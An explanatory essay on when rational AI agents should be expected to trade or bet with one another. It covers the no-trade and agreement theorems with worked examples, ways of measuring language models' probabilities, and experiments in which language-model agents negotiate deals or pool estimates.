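# When rational AI agents should be expected to trade or bet with one another

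## What a bet is, and why agents trade at all

A bet is an agreement that divides a fixed total between the parties according to how an uncertain event turns out. Since the 1970s, economists and game theorists have studied when rational agents should bet. Their best-known results show that, under fairly standard assumptions, agents who differ only in their private information should not bet with each other. These results apply to anything that forms probabilities and acts on them, whether a grain trader or a computer program. They matter more in practice now that AI systems buy and sell. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026), a trade-press report, describes AI agents that already negotiate supplier contracts.

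Suppose two such purchasing agents, A and B, work for companies that are waiting for goods on the same ship. Someone offers them an even-money bet in which B pays A one dollar if the delivery is late, and A pays B one dollar if it is on time. Each agent has seen part of the tracking data. From its part, A thinks the delivery is more likely than not to be late, so it is inclined to accept. Then A learns that B is inclined to accept too. B wins only if the goods arrive on time, so B may well have seen evidence that they will. How far A should move its estimate, and whether it would still want the bet afterwards, depend on which of several possible reasons B has for being willing.

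### Motives for trade

The simplest reason to trade is that the parties have different tastes, needs or endowments (what each owns at the start). An AI agent that manages idle processors can swap computing time for a dataset that another agent holds but lacks the hardware to use. Neither needs an opinion about the future, and if the goods are as described, both are better off whatever happens next. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a real market of this kind. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and then Claude agents negotiated for them without human intervention. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

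Even in such a market, the price determines how the buyer and seller split the gain. In parallel runs of the experiment, a stronger Claude model sold one person's broken folding bike for $65, while a weaker one sold it to the same buyer for $38. Both people may have been better off at either price, but the extra $27 is a transfer from the buyer to the seller.

Sharing risk is a second motive, and it can lead agents to bet even when they agree about everything. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An agent is risk-averse if each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Suppose A's company will have $100 if a delivery is on time and $36 if it is late, while B's company, which rents out emergency stock, will have $36 if it is on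 time and $100 if it is late. Both agents put the probability of lateness at one half, and both use the square root of money as utility. Without a deal, each has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. If B agrees to pay A $32 if the delivery is late, and A agrees to pay B $32 if it is on time, each company will have $68 for certain, with a utility of about 8.25. The deal therefore raises expected utility for both, although once the outcome is known, one of them will have paid out $32 and would have had more money without the contract.

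Private information gives agents a different reason to bet. An agent that has read a notice of a dock strike would like to bet on lateness against an agent that has not. This bet creates no gain for the two to share, because whatever the probability *q* of lateness, A's expected winnings from the one-dollar bet are 2*q* − 1 and B's are 1 − 2*q*, which sum to zero. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) distinguish this hope of finding an "advantageous bet" from the insurance and transactions motives, which can benefit both sides.

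Agents may also start from different probabilities. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it receives its private information, and priors are heterogeneous when they differ for reasons other than information received. For example, two models from different developers might have the same shipping records and no others, but one might put the chance of lateness at 0.6 and the other at 0.4. Each then expects to win 20 cents on the one-dollar bet, so both accept, although one's gain is still the other's loss.

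Speculative trade is trade whose only motive is that the parties expect different outcomes. Their expectations can differ because of private information or because of different priors, and an observer who sees only two opposed forecasts cannot tell which. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, restates the known result that new information does not lead to trade among agents who share a prior, and studies what changes when their priors differ. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade*, a theoretical paper on zero-sum contracts, likewise concludes that the direction of trade follows the disagreement between priors, not private information.

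Finally, someone outside may pay for the trading. A company that wants a forecast of late deliveries can open a subsidised market, whose operator always offers a price and accepts a bounded loss, and let its AI agents trade there. An agent with good evidence can then profit at the operator's expense without any other agent losing. Individual agents may still lose, but the group can profit overall, and the operator gets a forecast in return. Irrational traders can have a similar effect. Levin (2006) observes in the lecture notes *Knowledge and Equilibrium* that their losses create gains for rational traders.

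### What the other side's acceptance reveals

Suppose that tastes, risk and subsidies play no part in the delivery bet, and that A and B have the same prior. The only remaining reason to bet is private information. Milgrom and Stokey work through a numerical example that fits this case, adapted here so that a port issues one of five reports about the ship. A state is a full description of everything relevant, so each of the ten states combines a report with an outcome.

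| Port report | Probability, late | Probability, on time | What A learns | What B learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

The ten probabilities are the prior, and the last two columns show the agents' information partitions. An information partition divides the possible states into cells, and the agent learns only which cell contains the true state. The probabilities it assigns after updating on that information are its posterior. Because both agents hold the same prior, it is a common prior, meaning that all the agents' posteriors can be derived from it by updating on their different information. If the port issues report 3, A learns "3 or 4", and its posterior probability of a late arrival is (0.05 + 0.15) / 0.30, or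 two thirds. B learns "2 or 3", and its posterior probability of an on-time arrival is also two thirds.

If each agent looks only at its own data, both accept, and each expects to win 33 cents. One step of reflection does not change this. A can work out that B's own data would favour an on-time arrival under either report 3 (with probability two thirds) or report 4 (five ninths), so A seems to learn nothing new from B's willingness to bet. B can reason the same way about A.

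Once the agents reason all the way through, neither has a reason to bet. Under report 1, B knows the report and refuses, since the probability of lateness is 0.8. So if A has learned "1 or 2" and B accepts, the report must be 2, and the probability of lateness is only a quarter. A should therefore refuse whenever it has learned "1 or 2". By the same reasoning from the other end of the table, B should refuse whenever it has learned "4 or 5". This matters when A has learned "3 or 4". B would refuse under report 4, so if B accepts, the report must be 3, under which late and on time are equally likely. B's acceptance should therefore move A's estimate from two thirds to one half. At even money the bet is then worth nothing, and the slightest risk aversion makes both agents decline it.

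In *Don't Bet on It*, Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982) model two parties discussing a proposed bet. If it is common knowledge that the parties share priors and that each knows how the other's information is structured, discussing whether the bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable. Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem extends the point to many kinds of trade.

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Under reports 2, 3 and 4, each agent's own data favour its side of the bet. When the port issues report 3, A can tell only that the report is 3 or 4, and B only that it is 2 or 3, so both know that each agent's data favour its side. But this fact is not common knowledge, because A does not know that B knows it. As far as A can tell, the report might be 4. B would then have learned only "4 or 5" and could not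 rule out report 5, under which A's data point to an arrival on time.

Under a test given by Levin, an event is common knowledge if it contains a set of states that includes the true one, and each agent's cells all lie entirely inside or entirely outside that set. The cells in the table overlap in a chain from report 1 to report 5, so the agents' only common knowledge about the report is that it is one of the five. In Levin's four-state example, one agent can't tell state 2 from state 3, the other can't tell state 1 from state 2, and both always recognise state 4. If the true state is 1, 2 or 3, it is common knowledge that it is not 4.

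Two agents can thus each know that the other finds a bet attractive and still make it. But by Aumann's agreement theorem, if they have a common prior and their posterior estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal.

### Where to find a language model's probabilities

All of this presupposes agents that have probabilities, but a language model produces text. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a workable sense in which a model can have probabilities. They suppose that a single number underlies all of a model's outputs about an uncertain event, and test whether that number predicts its responses to new prompts. They tested each model on 500 cases in each of three settings (kidney-disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf and the results of social-science experiments), using 16 prompts, some asking for probabilities and others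 for decisions or bets. For highly capable models, the inferred number correctly predicted the order of held-out responses roughly 80 to 95% of the time. It did much worse for weaker models. One can use such a number without deciding whether the model really has beliefs.

Researchers look for it in stated forecasts, in choices, and in the frequency of answers over repeated samples.

A stated forecast is the easiest to get, since one only has to ask, but it may not obey the rules of probability. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treated forecasts of stock returns as prices at which anyone could bet. One model put 0.4000 on a return in one range, 0.3833 on a return in the next range, and 0.8167 on a return in either. Someone who bought the two separate bets at those prices and sold the combined one would profit whatever the stock did, which is called a Dutch book.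 Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 to about 20 cents per dollar staked. Andrews and Sarkar add that such responses may or may not correspond to a model's "true" beliefs.

An experimenter can infer a model's probabilities by fixing the payoffs and observing its choices. If a bet gains *r* dollars when an event happens and loses one dollar otherwise, an agent that maximises expected winnings should take it whenever it gives the event a probability above 1/(*r* + 1). *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) averaged five forecasts made from the evidence alone, then asked models to make decisions with stated payoffs. Small models often acted against their own forecasts, and the forecasts shifted once payoffs appeared. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found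 that models' actions in diagnosis tasks revealed information about the patient that their stated probabilities left out, although the gap was small for the strongest models. The size of a stake can be informative too. In a betting game with a fictional currency, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) found that bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time and bets under 1,000 coins about 74%.

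However, a choice depends on both probability and attitude to risk. Smolin and Wilder describe a model that gives an event a 60% probability but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds, when any probability above a third should be enough to accept. The model may be incoherent or risk-averse, and the refusal alone does not show which. In their data, models often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt framed the action as a bet, though this effect largely disappeared in the strongest model.

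The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measures confidence as the share of samples that agree on the most common option. It also reads the model's internal probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). For one-token answers sampled without adjustment, the frequencies approach these probabilities as the number of samples grows. Frequencies need careful interpretation because they measure how much the answers vary, which can differ from how likely the model considers an event. If a model puts the probability of lateness at 70% and has to name the more likely outcome, it should answer "late" every time, not 70% of the time. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the probabilities a model stated for its own choices differed markedly from those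 implied by its actual choices.

Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can give very different results. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked models for confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer and a loss of two for a wrong one. Under that scoring, a model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds two thirds. Yet when models stated confidence of 90% or more, they passed on the same question 26.8% of the time, and the correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Agreement across repeated samples separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as stated confidence did. These small models had at most 7 billion parameters, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest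 that the best current models are far more consistent. Still, anyone who claims that two AI agents have the same prior, or different ones, should say how they measured it.

We would expect rational agents to draw the right conclusion from each other's willingness to bet, cooperating agents to want much the same things, and copies of one model to start from much the same probabilities. Each of these conditions could remove a different motive for trade. Which motives remain when agents are rational, cooperative or copied?

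## Why agents with one prior cannot knowingly disagree

When the port issued report 3, each purchasing agent's data supported its own side of the bet, and each agent knew this about the other. Their disagreement could last only because it was not common knowledge. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved the general result that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. This holds even if their evidence is quite different and neither knows what the other's evidence is. The proof takes only a few lines once common knowledge is precisely defined. The theorem is about probabilities, not bets, but the case against speculative trade rests on similar reasoning.

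### The proof

The proof works by counting the same states twice. Suppose there are twelve equally likely states. A's information partition divides them into four cells of three, and B's divides them into three cells of four. The cells overlap in a chain, so nothing narrower than the whole set is common knowledge. If it were common knowledge that A puts the probability of a late delivery at one third and B puts it at one half, those probabilities would have to hold in every cell. The delivery would then be late in four of the twelve states according to A's cells and in six according to B's, which is a contradiction.

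A would need a posterior of one third in all four of its cells, because a different posterior in even one cell would prevent common knowledge. Each cell would then contain one state in which the delivery is late, for a total of four. By the same reasoning, each of B's three cells would contain two late states, for a total of six. But A and B divide the same twelve states, so the two totals must be equal.

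The general proof adds up probabilities instead of counting. In it, *p* is the common prior, *E* is the event, and *a* and *b* are the two agents' posteriors.

1. Start with the true state and add every other state in A's cell. Then add all of B's cells that overlap with these states, then all of A's cells that overlap with those, and so on until nothing new comes in. The resulting set, *P*, is made up of whole cells of A's, and also of whole cells of B's. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout *P*.
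2. If A's posterior is common knowledge, it equals *a* in every one of A's cells inside *P*. So for each such cell *C*, *p*(*E* and *C*) = *a* × *p*(*C*).
3. Adding these equations together for all of A's cells in *P* gives *p*(*E* and *P*) = *a* × *p*(*P*). So *a* is the prior probability of *E* given *P*.
4. The same sum over B's cells shows that *b* is also the prior probability of *E* given *P*. Therefore *a* = *b*.

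The last step needs the common prior. If the agents had different priors, *a* and *b* would be averages under different probabilities, and nothing would force them to match. (Whether rational agents can have different priors is a separate dispute.)

Step 2 needs common knowledge because, if the agents only knew each other's posteriors, those posteriors could still take other values in other cells of *P*.

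The agents also have to know each other's partitions. Aumann argues that this assumption loses no generality, because a full description of a state already includes what each agent learns in it. In practice the assumption is demanding, because A must know what B would have concluded in every possible state, including those that did not occur.

### How conversation produces agreement

Agents can reach common knowledge by talking. Aumann imagines two people who give every possible weighting of a coin the same prior probability. One sees a toss land heads and the other sees a different toss land tails, so their posteriors for heads on the next toss are two thirds and one third. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to one half.

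Agreement is harder to reach if neither agent knows how many tosses the other has seen. Three heads and one tail also give a posterior of two thirds, so neither can tell from the posterior alone how strong the other's evidence is. They may have to announce revised posteriors several times, but by Aumann's theorem they continue until the posteriors are equal.

An example with nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, shows how announcing posteriors leads to agreement. Agent 1's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and agent 2's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. Both agents estimate the probability of the event {3, 4}, and the true state is 1. They take turns announcing their posteriors, and each announcement rules out the states in which the speaker would have given a different number.

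| Speaker | Announcement | States ruled out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | In these states agent 1 would have announced 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 5, 6 | In these states agent 2 would have announced 0 |
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 4 | In state 4 agent 1 would now be certain and announce 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | none | The agents agree |

Each agent already knows the posterior that the other will announce first. Agent 1 knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so it knows that agent 2 has the cell {1, 2, 3, 4} and a posterior of one half. Agent 2 knows that agent 1 has either {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and a posterior of one third in both cases. The agents therefore know that they disagree, and by how much, before either one speaks.

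Agent 2 revises its probability only after agent 1 announces one third a second time. If the state had been 4, agent 1 would have begun with {4, 5, 6}, and agent 2's announcement of one half would have eliminated 5 and 6. Agent 1 would have known that the state was 4 and announced a probability of 1. Since agent 1 repeats one third, agent 2 can rule out state 4. It is left with states 1, 2 and 3, and its probability becomes one third.

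*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that such a process always ends in agreement after finitely many steps, provided that each agent's partition has finitely many cells. Each informative announcement splits at least one cell, which can happen only finitely many times. Once announcements are no longer informative, the posteriors are common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem. However, agreement can take arbitrarily many steps. For any number *n*, there is an example in which both agents repeat the same conflicting posteriors for *n* − 1 steps and agree at the next.

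So a long disagreement does not show that anyone is irrational. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that almost any finite sequence of announced probabilities could come from two rational agents with a common prior. The only exceptions are sequences in which one agent announces 0 or 1 and the next announcement differs. In one of the paper's examples, the agents agree on one quarter for four announcements in a row and then jump to three quarters. The proof constructs a set of states to fit each sequence, so the result applies to an observer who does not know what evidence the agents have. An experimenter who hands out the evidence can calculate what rational agents would announce, as in the table, and compare this with what the real agents announce.

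### Agreement can leave information unused

In the nine-state example, sharing their evidence would not have improved the agents' estimates. Combining the cells {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 4} leaves {1, 2, 3}, which again gives a probability of one third. In other cases, though, agents can agree on a probability that does not reflect most of what they know.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a simple case. One agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the supplier delivered. The order and the delivery are independent, and each is equally likely to be either type. When someone asks whether they match, each agent correctly answers 50%, whichever type it has seen. The agents agree at once, their posteriors are common knowledge, and they could repeat "50%" forever without learning anything. If each had named the type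 it saw, both would have known the answer.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis noted in 1982 that such cases are rare. If the prior is picked at random, then with probability 1 the agents reach the answer that pooling their evidence would give after a single step of the process. Two different pieces of evidence would almost never lead to exactly the same posterior, so each agent can infer the other's evidence from the probability it states. But this requires agents to state their probabilities to unlimited precision, and an agent that answers in whole percentages will often give the same answer for different evidence. Symmetry in the question can also make different evidence lead to the same posterior, as can happen when the question is whether two things match.

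### The cost of agreeing

Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two agents with a common prior can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that does not depend on how much they know. Suppose they take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability. They need at most 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, 64 messages are enough to come within 0.25 with probability 75%, and 1,000 are enough to come within 0.1 with probability 90%. Aaronson had expected to find that agreement could take far too long, and that this was why honest, rational people might go on disagreeing.

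The proof tracks the mean square of the latest estimate, which is the average of its square over all states. When B hears A's estimate and updates, B's new estimate may be higher or lower than A's but equals it on average. Spreading numbers out around an average raises their mean square. If B's new estimate still differs from A's by more than ε with probability at least δ, the mean square has risen by more than δε². The same holds when A hears B's estimate. Since the estimates never exceed 1, neither does their mean square, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such rises.

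As a result, if Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice replies with 90%, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than 10 or 15%. Aaronson remarks that human arguments do not go like this.

The messages can also be short. If each agent announces only whether its estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" relative to what an outsider who heard the whole conversation would estimate, the number of messages stays of the same order. In some cases, repeated announcements need almost 1/ε² messages, while a scheme with deliberately noisy messages needs only two. Computation is a bigger obstacle. The running time of Aaronson's method for agents with limited computing power does not depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which makes the method impractical. The guarantee also holds only relative to the agents' own prior, so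 if they share a bad one, they may be confident of agreeing soon and be wrong.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) drops the assumption of a common prior, because an AI system cannot be expected to share one with every person it works with. For two agents and one task, the bound becomes of order *D* + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where *D* is the number of possible states of the task. The extra term, *D*, comes from a preliminary stage in which messages refine the agents' partitions until a single prior could account for both agents' posteriors. From then on, Aaronson's analysis applies. But *D* can be enormous, since thirty yes-or-no facts make more than a billion states.

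The preliminary stage relies on the claim that agents who still disagree will always learn something from a few more messages. This is false for the two models that have the same shipping records but different priors, 0.6 and 0.4, for a late delivery. Neither has private information, so they can exchange these numbers forever without changing either partition. The bound therefore applies only to agents who keep learning from each other's messages as long as they disagree.

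For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's time bound grows exponentially with *D*. If the agents are to pass for perfect reasoners, the bound is a number of steps with about 26 billion digits, even with a common prior, a single state and very loose tolerances. This is an upper limit for one method, so it does not prove that agreement has to be slow. The proven minimum for two agents and one task is only of order log(1/ε) bits.

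### When knowledge is nearly common

Common knowledge is hard to achieve because messages get lost and agents misunderstand each other. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced knowledge with confident belief. An event is common *p*-belief if everyone assigns it a probability of at least *p*, everyone assigns a probability of at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on indefinitely. They showed that if two posteriors are common *p*-belief and *p* is near 1, the posteriors must be close. Zvika Neeman later tightened their bound.

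In *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) isolate a step in Neeman's argument that is enough to derive a bound of 1 − *p*. Suppose A's posterior is *a* throughout one set of states and B's is *b* throughout another, and that each set has a probability of at least *p* given the other. Let *m* be the event's probability given the overlap of the two sets. At least a share *p* of A's set lies in the overlap. The event could hold in all or none of the remainder, which is at most 1 − *p*, so *a* is between *pm* and *pm* + (1 − *p*). The same limits apply to *b*, so *a* and *b* can differ by at most 1 − *p*, or five percentage points if *p* is 0.95.

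Pawlowitsch and colleagues prove a similar bound that also works for continuous quantities. It requires a set of states that each agent can recognise almost perfectly, with errors amounting to at most a share δ of the set's probability. The agents must also have the posteriors in question throughout the set, except on a share ε of its probability. (Here δ and ε measure departures from common knowledge, not Aaronson's tolerances.) If 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, the posteriors can differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ). If δ and ε are both 1%, the gap is at most about three percentage points.

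Aumann's theorem also extends to agents who each know only roughly what the other thinks. If it is common knowledge that A's posterior lies in one range and B's in another, the ranges must overlap. For example, it cannot be common knowledge that A puts the chance of lateness above 60% and B puts it below 50%.

All these results require the agents to be confident at every level of "everyone knows that everyone knows". Being certain at finitely many levels is not enough, even if the number is large. In the 1982 examples, the agents repeat their conflicting numbers round after round. Each learns more about what the other knows, but the gap between their numbers does not shrink until the end.

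### Calibration in place of full rationality

A perfectly rational agent in Aumann's sense must hold a prior over every possible state and update it exactly, which no real agent can do for a complicated problem. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel et al., 2024) gives a much weaker condition that still leads to agreement. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model see different information about each patient. Each day they exchange predictions about a new patient until the predictions are close enough, and then they find out what was wrong.

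A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Collina and colleagues require "conversation calibration", which also takes the other party's last message into account. For example, on the days when the doctor says 50% and the model replies 70%, 70% of the patients must turn out to have the disease. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, in every round, and for the doctor's replies to the model. Neither party needs a prior, and anyone with the record can check whether the condition holds.

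Agreement follows because a calibrated reply that differs from the previous prediction must improve on it. If 70% of these patients have the disease, predicting 50% gives an average squared error of 0.25, and predicting 70% gives 0.21. The improvement is the square of the gap between the predictions, 0.2² = 0.04. So each further round in which the parties disagree by more than ε cuts the average squared error by more than ε² on the days that reach that round. Since the error cannot fall below zero, over a long enough run the parties come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a share δ of days.

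This matches Aaronson's rate, and rational agents with a correct common prior satisfy the condition automatically. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to make any predictive model approximately calibrated in conversation. But the guarantee concerns long-run frequencies, so it doesn't cover one particular patient, or two agents who meet only once, unless the agents are rational in the older sense.

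In another version, the doctor and the model each name only the treatment they think best, instead of exchanging numbers. They reach approximate agreement about what to do in at most 1/(εδ) rounds. But as with the connectors, they may agree without having used everything they know.

### What language models achieve when they exchange estimates

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, constructed a problem that shows how much information can disappear when agents exchange only actions. In a three-round version, Alice and Bob must choose between actions 0 and 1. There are three hidden bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice sees bits 1 and 3, and Bob sees bit 2. The probability that action 1 is right is

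½ + 0.20 × (bit 1) + 0.15 × (bit 1 × bit 2) + 0.10 × (bit 1 × bit 2 × bit 3).

Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. If the agents announce probabilities, Alice begins with 0.70, because she can't yet evaluate the terms that involve Bob's bit. Bob infers bit 1 from her number and announces 0.55. Alice then infers bit 2 and announces 0.45, which is the correct probability given all three bits and favours action 0.

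If they announce only their preferred actions, Alice says "1". Bob, at 0.55, also says "1". But he would have said "1" at 0.85 too, so Alice learns nothing about his bit, stays at 0.70 and says "1" again. They agree throughout but choose the worse action, which happens a quarter of the time with these weights. Shi and colleagues prove that in longer chains, too, announcing exact probabilities reveals one new bit per round, while announcing actions reveals only the first bit as long as the first weight is larger than the second.

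Shi and colleagues then gave language models a more natural task. Two agents had to find a path through a six-by-six maze. Each could see only half of the cells, but together they could see the whole maze. In each round, an agent shared either its preferred next move or a set of probabilities for the possible moves. They tested four OpenAI models, none of them now among the strongest, on 30 mazes with 10 attempts at each.

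Exchanging stated probabilities worked about as well as exchanging moves, or worse, for GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. Shi and colleagues then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct the probabilities. It took an agent's stated probabilities and the previous message, and adjusted the probabilities to match how often each move had been right. For all four models, the average success rate after four rounds was at least twice as high with the corrected probabilities as with the raw ones.

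Part of this gain comes from the layout of the mazes. Every maze runs from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with a 50% chance each for down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rule did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better after several rounds, so it had learned something beyond the usual direction of travel.

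Small networks that Shi and colleagues trained on the mazes themselves provide better evidence that calibration matters. They did better when they exchanged probabilities than when they exchanged moves, and they improved from round to round. Performance collapsed when the experimenters made the messages overconfident and pulled them towards the previous speaker's view. A correction that used both the current and the previous message restored nearly all of it.

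Longer messages did not help the language models either. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes even when each agent received the other's full response, including its reasoning where available. Yet GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of them when it worked alone and saw the whole maze.

Chu and Shen measured such losses on problems for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian answer, the probability a perfect reasoner would reach from all the evidence. They tested three small open-weight models, two from Qwen and one from Google's Gemma family. Each agent reported its probability once, and a formula combined the reports.

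In one task, three agents each read a different sensor that was right 70% of the time, and had to judge whether a machine was faulty. The sensors' errors were independent, so the agents' probabilities contained all the information needed to combine their evidence. If the machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound beforehand, and all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent should report 70%. Each sensor gives odds of 7 to 3, and multiplying the three together gives combined odds of 343 to 27, or a probability of about 93%. If the agents also share some evidence, the formula divides out the extra copies of it. With this method, both Qwen models matched the exact answer in all 32 cases.

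The results were different when one agent knew a customer's requirements and the other knew a product's specifications, a fuller version of the connector problem. Combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases for every model. When a fixed rule passed the specifications to a model instead, it got all 60 right. Both Qwen models lost information by sending probabilities rather than facts. Better calibration could not have helped them, because the probabilities they reported were exactly right.

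An agent can receive all the facts and still answer wrongly. In another task, one agent had a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and a model had to look up one of them. When the larger Qwen model received the complete table in a compressed code, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. It got all 25 right when Chu and Shen let it reason for longer, and also when the agent with the question first said which entry it needed.

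## Why private information alone gives no reason to trade

An agent that accepts a trade reveals something about its probabilities, just as it would by announcing them. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, a risk-neutral agent (one that cares only about expected winnings) will buy it for 40 cents only if it thinks the event has at least a 40% chance. Other agents can work this out, so from an efficient starting point, private information alone never leads to a trade that all parties knowingly want. The proof is simplest for bets, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

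### The proof for bets

Suppose A and B have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that both accept a certain bet. Let *P* be the set of states from Aumann's proof, which is made up of whole cells of A's partition and also of whole cells of B's partition. Both agents then accept the bet in every state in *P*.

1. In each of A's cells inside *P*, A's expected winnings are at least zero, or A would refuse. So A's expected winnings given *P*, which are an average over these cells, are also at least zero.
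2. The same is true of B.
3. In every state, B loses what A wins. Because both agents average with the same prior, their expected winnings given *P* sum to zero.
4. Two numbers that are at least zero and sum to zero must both be zero. And if A's average over its cells is zero and no cell is below zero, A expects to win nothing in any of them. The same holds for B.

So neither agent expects a gain, whatever it has learned. A risk-neutral agent might still take the bet, since it doesn't expect a loss either, but a risk-averse agent will refuse.

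Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, credits this result for risk-neutral agents to Geanakoplos and Sebenius's *Don't Bet on It* (1983). Morris had earlier proved the converse, that agents without a common prior can always find some acceptable bet. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, builds on work by David Kreps to give a similar proof for a market with any number of traders. These traders see a price instead of each other's acceptances, so Tirole replaces *P* with the set of private signals that could have produced the price.

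Tirole illustrates the point with a seminar speaker who is willing to bet that a proposition is true. Only listeners who have a counterexample in mind will accept, so the speaker should not bet.

### A contract at 40 cents

The nine-state example shows how successive acceptances can undo a trade. The event is again {3, 4} and the true state is 1, so agent 1 knows the state is in {1, 2, 3} and agent 2 knows it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}. Someone proposes a contract that pays $1 if the event has occurred, at a price of 40 cents. The contract is worth 33 cents to agent 1 and 50 cents to agent 2, so before they interact, agent 1 would sell it and agent 2 would buy it. Suppose they take turns confirming the trade, and either can withdraw until it is final.

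| Decision | States ruled out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 offers to sell | none | Agent 1 would offer to sell in all three of its cells |
| Agent 2 agrees to buy | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | In these states agent 2 would know that the contract is worthless |
| Agent 1 confirms | 4 | In state 4 agent 1 would now be certain of the event and refuse |
| Agent 2 withdraws | | The contract is now worth only 33 cents to agent 2 |

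The agents can also do this in a single round of sealed orders. Agent 2 can work out that agent 1 will refuse to sell in state 4, because agent 1 will have learned {4, 5, 6} and will know that agent 2 would buy in state 4 but not in 5 or 6. A sale can therefore go through only in states 1, 2 and 3, where the contract is worth 33 cents on average, so agent 2 should not place the order.

If both agents ignored this reasoning, they would trade in states 1 to 4. Over those four states, agent 1 would collect $1.60 and pay out $2. It would have expected a profit because, on learning {4, 5, 6}, it counted on gains in states 5 and 6, where agent 2 never buys.

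### The general theorem

To cover insurance, swaps of goods and other trades that can benefit both sides, Milgrom and Stokey describe each state by an outcome, which affects what traders own or want, and a signal, which matters only as evidence about the outcome. In the delivery example the outcome is whether the ship is late, and the signal is the port's report. Their theorem has four conditions:

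- Every trader is risk-averse or risk-neutral.
- Before the private information arrives, the traders' holdings are Pareto-optimal. No trade that depends only on outcomes would make one trader better off, by its own beliefs, without making another worse off.
- The traders agree on how likely each signal is given each outcome. Milgrom and Stokey call such beliefs "concordant".
- After the information arrives, it is common knowledge that the proposed trade is feasible and that every trader likes it at least as well as no trade.

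Under these conditions, every trader is indifferent between the proposed trade and no trade. If all are strictly risk-averse, they do not trade. This holds whether they meet in an auction, on an exchange or in a private negotiation.

The proof uses the two companies that insured each other against a late or punctual delivery, so that each would have $68 either way. Suppose tracking data then arrive, and it is common knowledge that both companies' agents find some further trade at least as good as not trading, and that one of them strictly prefers it.

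1. The companies could have put a clause in the original contract: make this further trade if such a situation arises, and otherwise do nothing.
2. Before the data arrived, each company would have expected the clause to do it no harm, and one would have expected a gain. This follows from averaging over cells, as in the proof for bets.
3. The clause makes payments depend on the tracking data as well as on lateness. The companies could replace these payments with their average for a late delivery and their average for a punctual one. Because they agree on how likely each signal is given each outcome, they calculate the same averages, and the payments still balance. A risk-averse company likes the average at least as well as the gamble.
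4. The result is a contract on lateness alone that improves on the original one. But the original contract was Pareto-optimal, so no such improvement can exist.
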